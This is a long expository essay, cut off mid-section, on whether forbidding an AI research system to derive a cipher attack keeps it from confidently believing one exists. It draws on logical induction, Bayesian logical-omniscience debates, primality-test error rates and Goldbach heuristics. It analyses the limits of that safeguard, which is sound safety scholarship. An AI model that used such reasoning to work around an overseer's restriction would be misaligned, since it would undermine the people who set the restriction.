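# Whether refusing to derive a conclusion prevents confident belief in it

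## What declining a derivation is supposed to prevent

A derivation is the chain of explicit steps that leads from premises to a conclusion, as in a mathematical proof or a worked engineering design. People often come to believe a conclusion before they have derived it. Yitang Zhang's 2014 bound on the gaps between prime numbers left the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly two) unproven. Even so, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) recall in *Logical Induction* that the result tempted them to raise their confidence in the conjecture. Ordinary probability theory has no tools for working out how much their confidence should have risen.

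Someone who wants to prevent a reasoner from believing a conclusion may forbid the reasoner to derive it. Whether this works depends on how much the reasoner can come to believe without deriving it.

### A cipher and an instruction

Suppose a laboratory runs an AI system for research in mathematics and computer science, and tells it not to work out an attack on a widely used cipher. An attack here means a short procedure that recovers secret keys in far fewer steps than trying them all. The system could derive the attack but follows the instruction. It still reads papers, answers questions about cryptography and helps with related problems.

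The laboratory's aim is less clear than it looks, because it may be hoping to keep out any of three things. The first is the belief that an attack exists. That belief alone breaks no cipher, though it could move a bank to replace its software or persuade a rival group that a search is worth funding. The second is the more specific belief that a particular line of inquiry would lead to an attack if somebody followed it through, which could save a searcher a lot of work. The third is a construction rather than a belief: the attack itself, written out so that a person could run it.

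Of these beliefs, the belief that an attack exists is the hardest to prevent, because it follows if any one approach works. Anyone who notices this should be at least as confident that an attack exists as that any single approach works, and usually more confident. Suppose the system knows of seven approaches, gives each a 30 per cent chance of working, and treats them as independent. The chance that all seven fail is 0.7 to the seventh power, or about 0.08, which leaves a chance of about 0.92 that an attack exists. This figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence, and seven approaches to one cipher might well fail together. Still, a reasoner can be fairly sure that an attack exists while doubting that any particular approach will work.

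### No derivation, so no knowledge

There is a reasonable case for declining the derivation as a safeguard. The cipher's specification and much of the relevant mathematics are public, but getting from them to the conclusion takes reasoning. Without that reasoning, the conclusion remains implicit in the specification and not in anyone's mind. Mathematicians similarly keep calling an unproved claim a conjecture, however many instances they have checked. A long derivation also tends to leave a written trace that an overseer can look for.

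A norm of good reasoning also seems to support the safeguard. Garrabrant and colleagues collect a dozen or so criteria for a good mathematical reasoner from earlier literature. One of these, which they trace to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, is non-dogmatism, which means holding no extreme beliefs about mathematical facts without a basis in proof. A system that followed this norm and declined to look for a proof would apparently have to avoid extreme beliefs about the cipher.

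"Knowledge" is the wrong threshold because what a reasoner does depends on how confident it is, and confidence can come from sources other than derivation, such as how similar ciphers have fared, rules of thumb, numerical tests, and the word of other researchers. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1950) remarks that people in applied mathematics and chess often save time by assuming a theorem simply because they consider it very likely. In one of his examples, people take a term of a convergent sequence to be close to the limit merely because the last three terms are close together, and they continue the calculation without deriving that result.

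Non-dogmatism also protects against less than it seems to. Garrabrant and colleagues want to rule out a reasoner stuck at a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which updating by Bayes' theorem can never change. A reasoner can hold a probability of 0.97 on an unproved claim for as long as the evidence supports it without violating non-dogmatism.

### Uncertainty that thinking alone could remove

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Good introduces the idea by observing that his belief in rain tomorrow is more intense than his belief that the roof above him will collapse, and adds that the difference has nothing to do with emotion. On the usual account, which Garber (1983) describes in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, a degree of belief measures the confidence a person shows in choosing among bets and actions. An assessor can apply that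 account to a machine without deciding whether the machine feels convinced.

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish empirical from logical uncertainty with the example of a computer running a program that one has read. If the output depends on a coin toss that one did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, because somebody has to look to find out how the coin fell. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even, the uncertainty is logical. The answer follows from what one already knows, so thinking alone could settle it, but one has not had the time to work it out.

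The question about the cipher is mostly a logical one, like the question about the digit of pi. The cipher's specification determines whether a short enough procedure exists, just as the definition of pi determines the digit. Whether a given device implements the specification faithfully is an empirical question, and practical cases usually involve both kinds. Declining the derivation means not using the most direct way to remove a logical uncertainty.

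Declining to derive a conclusion works well as a safeguard for a late digit of pi. A reasoner that refuses to compute the digit, and has no quick way of guessing it, should assign a probability of one half to "the digit is odd" and one tenth to "the digit is a 7". If it announced without a reason that some very remote digit was almost surely a 9, Garrabrant and colleagues would suspect its methods. The twin prime conjecture is different because partial results and patterns bear on it, so a reasoner can move far from its initial probability without a proof. The dispute about the safeguard is therefore largely about whether the cipher is more like the digit or the conjecture. A system with access to years of published cryptography is probably less ignorant of a cipher's weakness than of a late digit of pi.

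### Why ordinary probability theory leaves no room for it

One would expect probability theory to prescribe a credence for the reasoner who has not yet done the calculation. In its ordinary form it cannot. Garrabrant and colleagues let φ stand for the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and the argument then takes three lines:

1. If A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because B holds in every case in which A holds.
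2. If φ is true, it is a truth of arithmetic and holds in every case, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ.
3. Therefore Pr(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ Pr(φ), and the reasoner must believe φ at least as firmly as it believes that 1 + 1 = 2.

The same argument applies to every other theorem. If φ is false, the same steps applied to its negation give φ a probability of 0. A credence of one tenth in φ therefore breaks the rules whether φ is true or false. Philosophers call the demand for certainty about every theorem logical omniscience. A reasoner that met this demand would already be certain whether the cipher has an attack, even if it declined to derive the answer.

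Good noticed the difficulty in 1950, using the example of the millionth figure of pi. The probability that it is a 7 must be 1 or 0, he notes, yet before anyone has calculated it, it is natural, at least for betting, to put the probability at about one tenth. He suggests changing one axiom so that two propositions need equal probabilities only if "you have seen" that they are equivalent. A theorem then acquires probability 1 when the reasoner has proved it, and a set of beliefs containing a contradiction becomes unreasonable when the contradiction is found, whereas under the old axiom it was unreasonable all along. Declining to derive a conclusion therefore has a limited effect under Good's axiom, because a reasoner that has not seen the proof doesn't have to be certain of the conclusion but doesn't have to doubt it either.

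The modern literature takes its notion of coherence from Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964): probabilities over the sentences of a formal language are coherent if they respect the logical relations among those sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues treat coherence as a property of the beliefs a reasoner would have with infinite time to think. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) gives reason to think that no computer, however large, could reach this ideal. It shows that when the language is rich enough for arithmetic, various natural ways of setting up such probabilities produce functions that no arithmetical formula can define and no program can compute. The most natural weakening makes the probabilities definable again, but they remain uncomputable. Any machine that reasons about arithmetic will therefore always have some logical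 uncertainty, even if it is not instructed to refrain from deriving conclusions.

In 1967, three years after Gaifman's paper, the philosopher Ian Hacking quoted a complaint about cost from the statistician L. J. Savage in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*. Savage observed that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking's remedy, like several later ones, suspends the first line of the argument above until the reasoner has established the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this remedy but point out that it doesn't settle what the credence should be before then.

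Garber reached the problem through the history of science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravitation from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. The philosopher Clark Glymour had asked how evidence that was old and already certain could raise anyone's confidence in a theory. Garber answers that confidence rose because of the discovery that the theory entails the evidence, not because of the evidence itself. A logically omniscient Einstein could not have made that discovery, because he would have known of the entailment from the start. Garber also finds the omniscience requirement absurd. He writes that not knowing the least prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing the number of volumes in the Library of Congress.

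Garber's fix is to treat probability theory as a hand-held calculator for one problem at a time. Only the sentences at issue are entered, and "A entails B" is treated as a single unanalysed sentence. One constraint ties that sentence to its meaning by requiring B to have probability 1 given both A and "A entails B". Garber then proves that some probability function satisfies this constraint and gives every such entailment sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except in the trivial case where A is a tautology and B a contradiction. Someone can therefore assign "The specification entails that an attack exists" a probability of 0.4 or 0.95 without incoherence.

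Garber's notion of coherence allows almost any probability for an entailment nobody has checked. That freedom is a real gain, but it gives an assessor no way to tell a well-founded 0.95 from a wild one. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) reports that the philosopher Ellery Eells later found flaws in Garber's arguments and in Hacking's solution. It also credits Eells with the point that the classic betting argument for coherence proves too much, because a bookmaker can exploit a reasoner merely by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner does not. The paper's own proposal, the logical inductor, has to withstand only bettors whose strategies a computer can work out efficiently.

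### How high a credence has to be

Near-certainty needs a meaning that does not rest on anybody's sense of conviction, and decisions supply one. Good holds that it is rational to maximise expected utility, that is, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. A threshold follows directly. Let c be the credence in a claim. Compared with doing nothing, acting on the claim gains g if it is true and loses l if it is false. The expected value of acting is c·g − (1 − c)·l, and this is positive exactly when

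c > l / (g + l).

If acting on a conclusion gains g = 1 when it is true and loses l = 9 when it is false, acting is worthwhile only at a credence above 0.9. A reasoner with a credence of 0.95 therefore acts, and would do the same after seeing the proof. Near-certainty here means a credence high enough that seeing the proof would not change what the reasoner does.

A derivation could still be worth having, because it might show that the claim is false. At a credence of 0.95 and with the same stakes, acting at once is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. Settling the question first, and acting only if the claim proves true, is worth 0.95. The reasoner should therefore give up at most the difference, 0.45, to get the derivation. In general this limit is (1 − c)·l, and at a credence of 0.99 it is only 0.09. This quantifies Savage's remark about wasteful computation. It also matters for the safeguard, because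 the more confident a reasoner already is, the less it gives up by declining to derive.

The threshold also depends on the stakes, so the same credence can change one decision without affecting another. Suppose a bank asks the research system whether to replace the cipher, and replacing it saves nine units if an attack exists and wastes one if none does. The threshold is then 0.1. To keep the belief from changing the advice, the rule would have to hold the system's credence below 0.1, which is a lot to expect of a rule against writing out a proof. If the decision is instead whether to announce publicly that the cipher is broken, with one unit to gain if it is and 99 to lose if it isn't, the threshold is 0.99, and the same rule might well be enough.

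Judging the laboratory's instruction therefore requires answering several questions. Can a reasoner, even in theory, be justifiably confident in theorems before it sees any proof? If so, how confident can it reasonably be in one particular claim, such as the claim about this cipher? If that confidence passes the relevant threshold, how much closer does the belief bring anyone to a usable attack? How could a tester find out whether an actual AI system holds a conclusion it has never worked out? The laboratory can then ask whether its instruction should cover only the derivation, or also forming an opinion, stating it, and handing over an attack.

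## How a reasoner comes to believe theorems before they are proved

Some reasoners make no use of a claim until they have proved it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes one called FairBot, a program that plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. FairBot reads the other program's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. A version by Andrew Critch searches only proofs up to a fixed length, so it always stops. If that length were set to zero, FairBot would betray every opponent, including those that were going to cooperate. Refusing to derive a conclusion fully prevents a reasoner like this from using it, because only a proof affects what the reasoner does.

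An agent that meets an unfamiliar program may need degrees of confidence in claims about it before any proof is available. Levine points to logical induction, a 2016 theory by Garrabrant and colleagues, as one way to make such confidence precise. According to the theory, a reasoner can be justifiably confident in theorems before it sees their proofs if the theorems belong to a family with a pattern that an efficient program could detect.

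### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues picture a reasoner filling in a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence of a formal language and a column for every day. On day n, it writes down a probability for each sentence. The spreadsheet separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more effort. Most people, for example, know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but have to stop and count when the row of ones is much longer. The laboratory's instruction about the cipher depends on the same separation.

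Each probability then becomes a price. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Pₙ(φ) is the reasoner's probability for φ on day n. If Pₙ(φ) is 0.75, anyone may buy a share in φ from the reasoner on day n for 75 cents, or sell one to the reasoner at the same price. The sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on is a market, and a computer must be able to calculate every price in it.

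The reasoner receives proved sentences from outside, through a growing list that the theory calls a deductive process. D₁ is the list on day 1, D₂ is the list on day 2, and so on. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues also compare the list to a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs.

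The reasoner itself proves very little. Suppose somebody numbers the basic sentences of arithmetic and connects the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues to a theorem prover. The algorithm then receives only statements such as "#92305 or #19666 is true", without learning what the numbers stand for, and from these it develops beliefs about every arithmetical claim. A research system that declines to attack the cipher but reads the published cryptography is in a similar position, except that it understands what it reads.

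### Profit without limit

Testing the prices requires valuing shares in claims that nobody has settled. Garrabrant and colleagues use "world" for any assignment of true or false to all the sentences. A world is plausible on day n (in their terms, "propositionally consistent with Dₙ") if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. A plausible world may still contain a contradiction that nobody has exposed. For example, if some late digit of pi is a 2, a world in which it is a 7 remains plausible until the list excludes it, because a reasoner with limited time cannot rule it out sooner.

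A trader is a program that takes the day's number and the prices so far and places orders. The theory considers traders that run in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed to produce day n's orders grows no faster than some fixed power of n. One of the paper's examples is a trader that bets on simple arithmetic and against highly priced conjectures. It buys four shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one in Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The order costs $2.47. Once the list contains "1 + 1 = 2", the holdings show a profit whether Goldbach's conjecture is true (53 cents) or false ($1.53).

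A trader exploits the market if its net worth, calculated each day in every plausible world, never falls below some fixed loss but eventually rises above every limit. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence joins the list on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and in the worst plausible world its shares are worthless. On day 10 the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader's ten shares, which cost $5, are worth $10. After that, its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, and it never risked more than $4.50.

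The limit on losses excludes traders that stake ten times as much on each round as on the one before. They may profit on every round they finish, but their possible losses have no limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable although neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is added to the list of proved sentences, at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

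A market meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues argue informally that it should contain good beliefs. Suppose some efficient method picks out a pattern among the theorems. If the prices never came to reflect the pattern, a trader could use the method to make money without limit, and the market would fail the criterion.

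### Finding prices that no trader can beat

It isn't obvious that any market can meet the criterion, because each day's prices must account for trades that depend on those same prices. For example, a sentence might state that its own price today is below 50 cents. At 40 cents it would be true and buyers would profit, and at 60 cents it would be false and sellers would profit. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents could therefore profit at any price. To prevent this, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. If such a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

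Their algorithm combines all the polynomial-time traders into one. It brings in the traders one by one, scales down their orders so that none can lose more than a set budget in any plausible world, and gives later traders and larger budgets less weight. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can't gain. The proof that such prices exist uses a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. If the trader would buy 0.8 − p shares of a sentence at price p, the rule moves any price to 0.8, where the trader buys nothing. For many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain. The algorithm searches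 by brute force for prices close enough to these that the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which keeps its total gain below a dollar. If any single trader exploited the market, the combined trader would exploit it too, so no single trader does.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that nothing in this reasoner's algorithm directs it towards a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It is also hard to see how anyone could make it avoid one. The algorithm has no step that selects which questions to work on, so an instruction to decline a derivation would have to act on the list of established sentences.

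### The tenth theorem on the tenth day

The result that matters most for the safeguard is the paper's theorem on Provability Induction. It concerns a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, all of them theorems. The sequence must be efficiently computable, which means that a program can write out the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. The proofs may be as long as they like. For every such sequence, a logical inductor's prices satisfy

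Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

For any margin, however small, there is a day after which the inductor's credence in the nth sentence on day n is always within that margin of 1. If the sentences are all disprovable, the credence goes to 0 instead.

Suppose the proof of the nth theorem arrives on day 2ⁿ, so that the tenth arrives on day 1,024 and the twentieth on day 1,048,576. One might expect the reasoner to stay unsure of the tenth theorem for about a thousand days. To see why that can't go on for the whole sequence, suppose that the market's price for the nth theorem on day n is 90 cents or less infinitely often. A trader can then proceed as follows:

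1. On day 10 it finds the tenth theorem at 90 cents and buys one share. In the worst plausible world it has lost 90 cents.
2. It waits until day 1,024. The theorem is now on the list, so the share is worth $1 in every plausible world and the trader has secured a profit of 10 cents.
3. It looks for another theorem in the sequence at 90 cents or less, buys one share, and waits again.

After ten rounds the trader has secured $1, and after a thousand rounds $100, without ever having more than 90 cents at risk. If the bargains never ran out, its profits would grow without limit and it would exploit the market. A logical inductor can therefore offer such bargains only finitely many times. The same argument applies to every price below $1, since even the profit of one cent a round from buying at 99 cents would add up without limit.

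In the full proof, the trader must meet two conditions that this version ignores. Its orders must change continuously with the price, so with these figures it would start to buy just below 95 cents and reach its full order at 90. It must also run in polynomial time, which may not be enough to detect immediately that a theorem has joined the list. It therefore uses a quick check that can be late to identify a settled sentence but never wrongly identifies one as settled.

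The pairing of the nth sentence with day n is arbitrary. The even-numbered sentences form an efficiently computable sequence of their own, and so do the odd-numbered ones, so the inductor eventually keeps up with two new theorems a day. By the same reasoning, it eventually keeps up with any polynomial rate, such as n² theorems by day n (100 by day 10, 10,000 by day 100). Another theorem shows that once the inductor has learned such a pattern, its credence in those theorems also stays high on later days.

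Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the result with a program that takes longer and longer to run as its input grows. The program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. Nobody can prove this in general, but one can prove it for any single input by running the program to the end. The sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" takes almost no time to write, so these sentences form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems. A logical inductor therefore comes to give the nth sentence a high credence by day n, however long the program would take to finish. This confidence about individual inputs doesn't require certainty about the general law, which a logical inductor never reaches because its credence in any sentence without a proof stays below 1 in the limit.

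The inductor also doesn't need to know which of the three numbers the program will output. Another of the paper's theorems implies that its credences in 0, 1 and 2 come to add up to about 1, and each may stay near a third. Related facts can then shift these credences. If a second program returns an error only on inputs for which the first outputs 0, the inductor learns to make its credence in the output 0 at least as high as its credence in the error. A research system that helps with problems close to the cipher collects constraints like this all the time, without taking any step of the forbidden derivation.

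The paper compares the situation to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced mathematical claims by insight and often without proof, and G. H. Hardy, who checked them rigorously. After Hardy has verified enough of the claims, he begins to trust later ones, including some that are far beyond his ability to prove. In the analogy, Hardy's beliefs correspond to the inductor's prices, his slow checking to the deductive process, and Ramanujan to a rule of thumb that generates claims. The example also covers testimony, since Hardy's confidence in a claim depends on its source and on how that source's earlier claims turned out.

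To apply the theorem to cryptography, we need a family of ciphers. Suppose that a short recipe defines an endless series of ciphers, that each one has an attack, and that the proofs of this get steadily longer. The sentences "cipher n has an attack" are easy to write down. As proofs for the early ciphers join the list, a logical inductor comes to expect attacks on the later ones, well before anyone has proved they exist. Forbidding the inductor to work on cipher 1,000 would not stop it from learning from the first 999.

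The confidence would also be well founded in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a logical inductor gives credences of about 80 per cent to infinitely many sentences in a sequence, and the proportion of those sentences that are true approaches a limit, then that limit is about 80 per cent.

### Digits that stay at ten per cent

A companion theorem, on learning pseudorandom frequencies, concerns claims that the reasoner stays ignorant about. One example is a sequence in which the nth sentence states that a certain digit of pi is a 7, where the digit's position is an extremely fast-growing function of n. The sentences are easy to write, but deciding any of the later ones would take an enormous computation. Although the digits are not random, they look random to a reasoner that can't compute them, so any definition of "looks random" has to refer to what a limited reasoner can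 do.

Garrabrant and colleagues define it through ways of selecting sentences. A selection gives the ith sentence a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, the weights must add up to infinity, and an efficient program must be able to work them out with the help of the market's prices. Let tᵢ be 1 if the ith sentence is a theorem and 0 if it is disprovable. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such selection,

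(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p as n grows.

So no efficient method can pick out a part of the sequence in which truths are more or less common than in the whole. When a sequence has this property, the theorem states that Pₙ(φₙ) → p. If no efficient method predicts the digits of pi, the credence goes to 10 per cent.

The argument again runs through a trader's profits. If the price of "this digit is a 7" kept falling to 8 cents, a trader could buy whenever it did. A hundred shares would cost $8, about ten of them would pay $1 each, and the trader would make about $2. At 12 cents it could sell a hundred shares for $12 and pay out about $10. Either way the profits would grow without limit, so the price has to approach 10 cents. (Provability Induction is in fact the special case in which every sentence is true and the frequency is 1, and this is how the full proof obtains it.)

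For claims like these, the laboratory's safeguard works only if no efficient pattern exists. Garrabrant and colleagues assume this for their result about pi and don't claim to have proved it. A laboratory would have to make a similar assumption about its cipher, and may not realise how strong that assumption is. Even if nobody has found a quick attack, there may be a quick way to guess whether an attack exists. The guess could be based on the cipher's resemblance to others that failed, which is the kind of efficient selection the definition rules out.

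Ignorance in this sense also doesn't mean a low credence. Suppose that 30 per cent of the ciphers in some family have an attack and no efficient test can identify them. A logical inductor will have a credence near 0.3 that each later cipher has an attack, and its credence will stay there if it declines to derive anything. A bank that uses one of these ciphers, and gains from replacing it at any credence above 0.1, should already do so. The base rate is reason enough, even though the refusal has kept the reasoner from learning anything specific about that cipher.

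### No date for any one claim

Provability Induction guarantees that credences approach 1 along an infinite sequence of theorems, but it puts no limit on how long this takes. For a margin of 0.1, there is some day N after which the nth theorem always has a credence above 0.9 on day n, and N could be 50 or larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Provability Induction therefore doesn't imply that a capable system will soon be sure of whatever theorem it declines to prove.

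The trader from the proof shows how weak the pressure on prices can be. If it buys the 1,024th theorem after collecting its first profit on day 1,024, it has to wait for the proof until day 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. By then it has earned 20 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader would profit faster. But the criterion only excludes profits that grow without limit over unlimited time, so a market can misprice a great many theorems and still satisfy it.

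"Logical Induction" also proves that no general timetable is possible. Suppose a computable formula took any sentence and any margin and returned a day, with the guarantee that if the sentence is a theorem, its price stays within that margin of $1 on every later day. A program could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof. The second looks for a margin, and a day after the one the formula returns for it, on which the price is still too low. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second can't. If it isn't a theorem, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory strong enough to describe computations, so the formula cannot exist. Bounds may still exist in particular cases, but the paper supplies none, and it leaves the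 trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem.

Garrabrant and colleagues remark in their shorter 2017 paper that the choice of polynomial time for the traders isn't essential. The longer paper considers restricting the traders to linear time, which would give an inductor that needs less computing but misses more patterns. How confident a reasoner can become in a theorem before proving it therefore depends on how much computing it can use to find patterns, which is separate from how much it uses for derivations. A rule that limits only derivations leaves the computing for finding patterns available. Levine's account of the criterion, written a decade after the original paper, still defines exploitation by unbounded profit, so it too concerns the long run and gives no date by which the reasoner will believe a given theorem.

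Another theorem, on finite perturbations, shows that the logical induction criterion can't predict a market's prices on a particular day. If two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a logical inductor whose prices are all set to 0 on day 23. A trader can get shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for free that day, but its orders for one day are finite, so its gain is finite and the market still meets the criterion.

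It follows that the criterion places no constraint on the credence in a particular claim on a particular day. If we replace any logical inductor's price for the sentence "this cipher has an attack" on day 500 with 0.01, 0.5, or 0.99, the resulting market is still a logical inductor, by the theorem on finite perturbations. So we can't tell just from knowing that a reasoner is a logical inductor whether it is nearly certain of the attack on day 500 or hardly believes in it.

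A defender of the stronger reading could reply that nobody meets a reasoner on an arbitrary day with arbitrary prices. If a system has been right about the last few hundred members of a family, it has probably learned the pattern, and its credence in the next member is probably sound. This inference is sensible, but it rests on the system's record rather than the theorem. Records can also mislead. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence made of clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, in which all the sentences in a cluster are true or all are false, depending on whether some unpredictable digit of pi is even. The right credence for a late sentence is 50 per cent. Yet the tenth cluster has a billion sentences, and if they are all true, a reasoner that gave each one 50 per cent will look far too cautious. Claims about a single cipher may well form such a cluster, since many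 of them could depend on one hidden fact about its design.

A single claim also belongs to many sequences. "This cipher has an attack" belongs to one series about ciphers of the same design, another about ciphers of the same age, and another about claims made by the same research group. A logical inductor eventually predicts each series well if the series has a pattern that can be computed efficiently, but an assessor can't tell from the theory which patterns the inductor has learned by a given day or which is most relevant to the cipher. No AI system in use is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues say the construction is not meant for practical use, and they compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no computer can run but which has influenced practical methods.

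A reasoner can become confident in theorems before it has proofs of them, as a logical inductor does for every efficiently computable family of theorems. But if the late digits of pi are as hard to predict as they seem, even a good reasoner will remain unsure of some statements about them until it has a proof. To put a number on the cipher's security, an assessor needs an argument about that particular cipher, such as a heuristic estimate of how likely an attack is.

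## How confident one can be in a single unproved claim

Logical induction guarantees nothing about a single sentence on a single day, so anyone who wants a probability for one claim has to ask how often the evidence for it is misleading. A theorem gives that rate for a few claims, but for most it comes from an estimate that may be wrong or from the track record of whoever vouches for the claim.

### A test with a known error rate

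Cryptographic software needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long. It usually finds them by drawing random numbers and testing each with the Miller–Rabin test, which Michael Rabin published in 1980, building on earlier work by Gary Miller. To test an odd number n, the program writes n − 1 as 2^s·d, with d odd, and draws a random base a below n. It divides a^d by n and takes the remainder, then squares that remainder s − 1 times, taking the remainder again each time. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens, n is certainly composite. For n = 15 and a = 2, for example, d is 7 and s is 1, and 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 8, which is neither 1 nor 14, so 15 is composite.

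Rabin proved that an odd composite number passes his primality test for at most a quarter of the bases. The probability that it passes k rounds, each with a new random base, is therefore at most 4^(−k), which is about 9 × 10^(−13) for k = 20.

That figure limits the chance that a composite passes. The limit on the chance that a number which has passed is composite is higher, because primes are rare and most numbers tested are composite. About one in ln(2^1024) ≈ 710 numbers of 1,024 bits is prime. Among 710 random ones we expect one prime, which always passes, and 709 composites, which produce at most 709 × 9 × 10^(−13) ≈ 6 × 10^(−10) false passes. A number that passes 20 rounds is therefore composite with probability at most about 6 × 10^(−10), or one in 1.6 billion. A proof of primality would change a decision only if the harm from acting on a false prime were more than about 1.6 billion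 times the benefit of acting on a true one.

The true error is far smaller, because few composites come near the worst case. Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average Case Error Estimates for the Strong Probable Prime Test*, considered software that draws random odd numbers of b bits until one passes a single round. They proved that the result is composite with probability below b²·4^(2−√b). For 1,024 bits that is 2^(−40), or about 9 × 10^(−13), so the error after one round is already below the worst-case bound for twenty.

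That average holds only for numbers drawn at random, but Rabin's bound holds even for a number chosen by an attacker, provided the attacker can't predict the bases. In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) built composites that several widely used software libraries accepted as prime, because the libraries chose their bases predictably or ran too few rounds.

Nobody has a comparable test for the claim "this cipher has an attack", and there is no current prospect of one. Whenever the claim was false, the test would have to show that it was false at a known rate.

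### How many exceptions to expect

Goldbach's conjecture concerns infinitely many even numbers, so testing a random sample of them can't settle it. Mathematicians believe it largely because of a heuristic argument, an estimate that rests on a default assumption instead of a proof. Here the assumption is that primes behave as if they were scattered at random with their known density.

1. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime.
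2. There are about n/2 ways to split n into two parts. If the parts are prime independently of each other, each split consists of two primes with probability about 1/(ln n)².
3. The expected number of such splits is therefore about n/(2(ln n)²), and the chance that there are none is about e^(−n/(2(ln n)²)).

The formula gives 2.4 splits for n = 100, where there are actually six, and 59 for n = 10,000, where there are 127. The estimate is too low mainly because it ignores parity. When n is even and one part is odd, the other part must be odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published a corrected formula in 1923, and for large n it never falls below about 0.66n/(ln n)², which is still more than the crude formula gives.

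Adding up the chances of failure gives an expected number of counterexamples. The crude formula gives about four for the even numbers between 100 and 1,000, and about 0.002 for all the even numbers above 1,000. Anyone can check in an afternoon that there are no exceptions below 1,000. Only the small numbers had a real chance of being exceptions, so this check removes most of the reason to doubt the claim.

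Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014) checked Goldbach's conjecture for even numbers up to 4 × 10^18. For an even number n of that size, ln n is about 42.8, and the expected number of ways to write n as a sum of two primes is about 1.1 × 10^15. The expected number of counterexamples above that limit is roughly 10^(−4.7 × 10^14), a decimal point followed by about 470 trillion zeros.

No reasoner should be that confident. The figure holds only if the assumption about the primes is right, and the chance that it is wrong is much larger than the chance of an exception if it is right. Suppose a reasoner gives one chance in 1,000 to some hidden regularity among the primes, and one in ten to that regularity, if it exists, causing an exception. Its credence in Goldbach's conjecture is then about 0.9999, and further checking would barely raise it. These two inputs are invented, but any sensible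 replacements would still make a hidden regularity the main source of doubt.

Such assumptions can fail, as they do for the equation a³ + b³ = c³. There are about N³ ways to choose three positive whole numbers up to N, and a³ + b³ − c³ takes values of size up to about N³, so each choice should give zero with a probability of about 1/N³. Each doubling of N should then add a roughly constant number of solutions, making infinitely many in all. In fact there are none, for algebraic reasons that the estimate leaves out.

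The same count suggests that a fourth power should sometimes equal the sum of three other fourth powers. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that this never happens. Noam Elkies found an example in 1988, which disproved the conjecture and agreed with the heuristic. Before then, someone who knew only that nobody had found a solution would have had no reason to treat the two equations differently.

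### Rules for arguments that are not proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has tried to formalize such arguments. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of heuristic arguments and returns an estimate that later arguments can revise. In the Goldbach example, the density of the primes would be the first argument and the remark about parity the second.

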